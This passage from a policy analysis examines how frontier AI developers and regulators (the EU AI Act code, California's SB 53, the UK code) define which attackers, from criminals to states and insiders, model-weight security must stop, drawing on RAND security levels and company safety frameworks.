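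A design basis threat cannot show whether the attackers it describes exist or how likely they are to attack. It also does not measure what would happen if slightly stronger attackers came. A developer that writes its own design basis threat has an incentive to describe attackers it can already stop.

### Does RAND's scale avoid the likelihood problem?

RAND's scale works much like a set of five design basis threats. A developer can use it without knowing how often operations of each grade occur. The scale also accounts for attackers who switch routes, because each level is meant to cover every route feasible for operations of that grade.

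The likelihood problem comes back when the leaders have to choose a level. Suppose that moving the weights from SL3 to SL4 would cost $50 million a year and cut an OC4 operation's chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent. If a theft would cost $2 billion, the break-even likelihood of an OC4 operation in a year is:

*$50m ÷ (40% × $2,000m) = 6.25%*

Decision makers using RAND's scale must therefore judge for themselves how likely an attack is. This is still better than a single risk score, because they can see which judgement they are making and can ask the security services about that alone. They may also decide that harm to the public justifies SL4 even if an attack is less likely.

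The chance of an OC4 operation may depend on what the developer does. A state that can steal the weights with a cheap OC3 operation has little reason to mount a stronger one. Once the developer reaches SL3, the cheap operation will probably fail, and the state will have to give up or spend more. If the developer's leaders estimate the chance of an OC4 operation from the number in the past few years, they will underestimate it most just after they improve their defences.

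## What do developers do in practice, and what do laws and codes require?

The largest AI companies publish part of their thinking about attackers in safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework by December 2025. These frameworks are mainly about harm that people or AI systems could do with a powerful model, so they cover misuse and the theft of weights in much more detail than attacks on staff or offices.

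### Which attackers do the frameworks cover?

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework and the Risk Management Framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*) and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Anthropic's detailed list of attackers comes from version 2.2 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025).

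| Developer and version | Attackers it plans against | What it leaves out | Terrorism or physical attack | Assessment method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026), with attackers from 2.2 (May 2025) | Criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most insiders, states using untargeted methods | Sophisticated insiders; states that target it with new methods | Terrorists as possible thieves of weights; physical security for the weights | MITRE ATT&CK, as an example of good practice |
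| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Novices and experts seeking biological or chemical weapons; cyber attackers | Harm well below thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Terrorists as possible users of such weapons | Its own threat models |
| Google DeepMind, 3 (September 2025) | Weapon-makers with low to medium resources; thieves up to a chosen RAND level | Thieves above that level | Terrorism not a separate risk | RAND's levels; its own steps for identifying, analysing and accepting risk |
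| Meta, 2 | State and non-state attackers, with high or low skill | Harm that is not catastrophic, or that attackers could do without AI | Attackers sorted by skill and resources, not by cause | Workshops with experts |
| xAI (August 2025) | Motivated thieves who do not work for a state | State thieves, by implication | Terrorism among the dangerous uses of its models | Tests of dangerous knowledge and of refusals |

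None of the methods in the last column is a complete process like those of ISO or NIST. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, the older counterpart of ATLAS for ordinary computer networks, also leaves the assessor to judge likelihood and harm.

Google DeepMind is the clearest about how capable a thief security should stop. Its 2025 framework recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 2 for models that could seriously help people make weapons or carry out cyber attacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Level 2 security isn't meant to stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee, so under these recommendations either might steal a model that could help with a biological weapon. Google DeepMind presented the levels as suitable for the whole industry, and argued that one company's precautions achieve less if its rivals don't match them.

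Meta gives more detail about who makes the decisions. It holds workshops with experts to look for new threat scenarios, and for certain catastrophic risks it includes government officials because only they have the necessary knowledge. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk rate the model's risk before safeguards are added. After staff have added safeguards and assessed the residual risk, one of the same two people decides whether to release the model. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it also lets the people who rate the risk approve the release.

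### Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to narrow the range of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under pressure from a state, while the earlier one had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it in a public changelog. Eight days after the change, it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

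Leaving a threat out of a company's standard does not make the threat less likely. In the worked example, the foreign service planned to recruit an engineer, who would have been out of scope under the revised footnote. The developer could have fully met its published standard without treating its largest risk.

Anthropic now recommends much stronger protection for the industry. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2026 version, reports that the policy names RAND's level 4 and recommends defences against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation is for all developers and does not describe Anthropic's own security. In August 2026 the company still said its safeguards could not stop sophisticated insiders or states using newly discovered software flaws.

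Dividing attackers into states and everyone else may also be less useful than it was. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, said that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If so, a framework that excludes states because of their resources may also unintentionally exclude some criminals. Describing the excluded operations, such as those that use a new software flaw, would be more precise than describing who carries them out.

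### How well do the frameworks identify risks?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave each company a percentage score, quoted the passages that supported it, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

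The criteria fall into four groups. The "best available" column in the table shows what an imaginary company would score if it copied whichever framework did best on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best available |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

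Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median company was weakest at identifying risks. Stelling and colleagues divided risk identification into three tasks: classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones, and modelling the steps by which a risk turns into harm. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. They test for risks already on their list, usually weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI, but have no stated process for finding others.

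On risk modelling, Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to connect each warning sign to a safeguard and show why it would keep the remaining risk acceptable. This requires a stated limit on acceptable risk, and every company scored below 25 per cent on setting one. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

The low scores partly reflect the choice of standard. SaferAI's researchers proposed the risk management framework behind the criteria, so a score of 18 per cent measures how far a company is from SaferAI's ideal, and there is no agreed pass mark. The comparison with the best available practice partly avoids this problem, because at least one company has already made each of those commitments. Even so, a company that made all of them would score only 47 per cent on identifying risks.

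Stelling and colleagues also warn that they scored written commitments, and that what a company does may be better or worse than what it has written. A developer could score badly despite having an excellent confidential threat assessment, or score well without ever checking who has access to its server room. They checked whether a commitment was present and did not judge its quality. The scores are also becoming dated, since two months later Anthropic replaced the version they assessed.

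### The December 2026 reports on OpenAI and Anthropic

Security reviews can reveal more than frameworks do about what a company has actually built. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that such reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. The newspaper's sources for the ratings were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

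One named expert agreed with them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said RAND had done them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters, which could not independently verify the newspaper's story.

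Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since outsiders cannot easily check rules such as two-person approval. But it does not show that the rating was too low, because reviewers without internal access could miss weaknesses as well as defences. Many news sites repeated the story within two days, but all relied on the Financial Times, so they add no evidence.

The best support for the rating comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by Faisal, describes the report the company published on 14 August, which covers February to July. According to the commentary, Anthropic admitted that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The company added that no frontier developer had yet reached the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

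The excluded insiders may explain why reviewers would put Anthropic slightly below level 3. OC3 includes disgruntled employees, so a company that leaves its most skilled staff out of scope has not fully met the level, even if it keeps out criminal hackers.

A developer at level 3 can probably keep its weights from criminals, industrial spies and single dishonest employees, but not from a leading state-sponsored group. The rating does not mean that a state has stolen anything or would succeed at the first attempt. It also does not cover staff safety or whether a data centre could keep running after a fire.

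Level 3 also does not indicate how well a company protects its discoveries. Faisal reports that two days before the Financial Times story, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to the codes that protect computer systems. Such a finding is more like an algorithmic insight than a file of weights, so measures designed for weights may do little to protect it. Companies that make such discoveries need a new entry for them in their risk registers, with its own rating for harm to outsiders.

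A break-in at OpenAI shows that weaker attackers remain a problem too. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI's systems with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Their team was much smaller than the ten people in an OC3 operation. But a developer can keep its weights behind further defences, so getting into some of its systems does not necessarily give an attacker access to them. The break-in is a reason to test those defences, but it does not show what OpenAI's security level is.

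Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would require the companies to cut systems off from outside networks, check suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow their research (Mehta, 2026: *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She also thought the government's classified threat assessments would help them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

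### What the EU's security goal requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to give both the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cyber-security protection. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations fall into this group. It applies to any company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act does not define "adequate" in detail.

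The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out some of the Act's requirements in more detail. Companies can voluntarily sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they comply.

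The code requires each signatory to define a security goal, a statement of the threat actors its security measures are meant to stop. The goal must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models. Of the rules compared here, this requirement is the closest to the British instruction to identify threats.

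The list does not name states. A company could therefore argue that it does not expect a state to attack, though this would be hard to defend after the warnings from MI5 and the American agencies. A draft from March 2025 was stricter and set RAND's level 3 as a minimum, with higher levels where appropriate. The final version lets the company choose the level.

It is also unclear whether a signatory may exclude its most skilled insiders, as Anthropic does. The company could argue that it covers insiders because it defends against most of them. A regulator could answer that a security goal is meant to cover the people with the greatest access. The code includes specific measures against insiders, such as background checks, but these do not establish how capable an insider the company must be able to stop.

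The code directs signatories to use up-to-date methods when they model how their AI could cause large-scale harm, and to build on written scenarios, but it does not require a named risk-assessment process for deciding which attackers to defend against. Its security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but staff and buildings face the same danger whichever model the company is working on.

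Under the Act, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit would be €60 million.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover models they use only internally as well as those they sell.

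Each framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". This phrase covers spies and employees but does not distinguish between an amateur and a state. The company also has to explain how it uses national and international standards, but it does not have to adopt any particular one. A developer could therefore comply by naming NIST's guide, ISO 31000 or a process of its own, provided it then followed what it described.

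The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Regulators therefore learn little about thefts that nobody can connect to an injury. If a foreign service quietly copied a model and used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft. The EU code is stricter, and companies that follow it must tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including stolen weights, within five days of learning of it.

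SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than Europe's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the worked example, the two-person rule cost $20 million a year, so a company would not adopt it just to avoid the fine.

A company can break this law by failing to follow its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises. A company that commits to "two-person approval for all access to weights" breaks its promise the first time an engineer accesses them alone, but a promise that it "may consider additional controls" is almost impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues found similarly noncommittal wording in most of the frameworks, including for decisions as important as pausing development.

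### What the British code and the European standard require

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. It is voluntary and applies to AI systems in general, so both frontier developers and small companies that build customer-service chatbots can use it. One of its 13 principles is to evaluate threats and manage risks. Under this principle, developers and the organisations that run AI systems should carry out threat modelling and repeat it when they change a system's settings.

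The code names attacks, such as data poisoning and attempts to work out what was in a model's training data, but not attackers. A developer could model every one of these attacks without considering whether a foreign state or a teenager was more likely to try it. The code leaves the choice of method to the developer, and lets those who run AI systems weigh the cost of security measures against their own tolerance for risk.

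ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard keeps the 13 principles. Companies have to follow it only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires them to, but a standard is easier to write into a contract than government advice. For example, a bank buying an AI system could require the supplier to show that it has modelled the threats to the system.

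| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it name attackers? | Does it require a particular process? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | The Act: developers of the most powerful models offered in the EU. The code: companies that sign | Non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected" attackers | A security goal, but no named method for setting it | Act enforceable since August 2026; code voluntary |
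| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Only "internal or external parties" | A published framework that the company must follow | In force since January 2026 |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to them | No; they name types of attack | Threat modelling and risk management, by any method | Both published and voluntary |

None of these rules requires a developer to assess the chance that a terrorist will attack its staff. The European duty to protect a model's infrastructure comes closest, but it concerns cyber security. A company could comply with all three rules without listing a fire in the loading bay in its risk register.

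### How much should a developer publish?

Outsiders would bear much of the harm from a stolen model, so they have a strong interest in knowing which attackers a company has decided not to stop. Publishing that decision lets them judge it, lets rivals copy good practice, and makes it harder for the company to weaken a commitment quietly. Anthropic's footnote was debated publicly only because the company had published both the old version and the new one.

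Published reports can also reveal mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. Other developers could check their own filters for the same fault.

Companies give several reasons for holding material back. Anthropic said in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it had removed proprietary information, preliminary analyses and details that could help attackers. Only the last is a security reason, and a reader who sees a redacted paragraph cannot tell whether it would have helped an attacker, a competitor or a critic.

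Publishing too much of an assessment can help an attacker. In the earlier example of two sites, revealing which one was weaker would show the attacker where to strike, and could raise the expected loss from 30 to 50. Publishing only the grade of attacker that both sites should stop would raise it much less, because the attacker would not learn which site to choose.

It is harder to say whether a company helps foreign states by admitting that it cannot stop them. The admission could lead to more attempts, because it suggests that an attack might be worth trying. But a capable intelligence service can probably discover the weakness for itself, and RAND's published scores already suggest that such services would have a good chance of succeeding against an ordinary company. The admission is more likely to be news to customers, investors and governments, who can press the company to improve.

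A developer could reasonably publish which kinds of attacker its assessment covers, which it excludes and why, the method it used, the date of the last outside review and the security level that review found, while keeping secret its list of weaknesses, the location of its weights and its estimates for particular attack routes. Someone independent still has to check the secret part, because otherwise the company could publish a reassuring summary of a poor assessment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers external review, including how the company selects reviewers and what access they get.

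California law lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years. Meta has promised to explain its redactions where this would not create undue risk, and to give the authorities summaries of its assessments of internal use where appropriate. Under the EU code, companies send their full frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks.

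A spy could still steal an assessment that is withheld from the public, so the developer should list the unredacted version as an asset, limit who can read it, and count every copy it sends to a reviewer or regulator.
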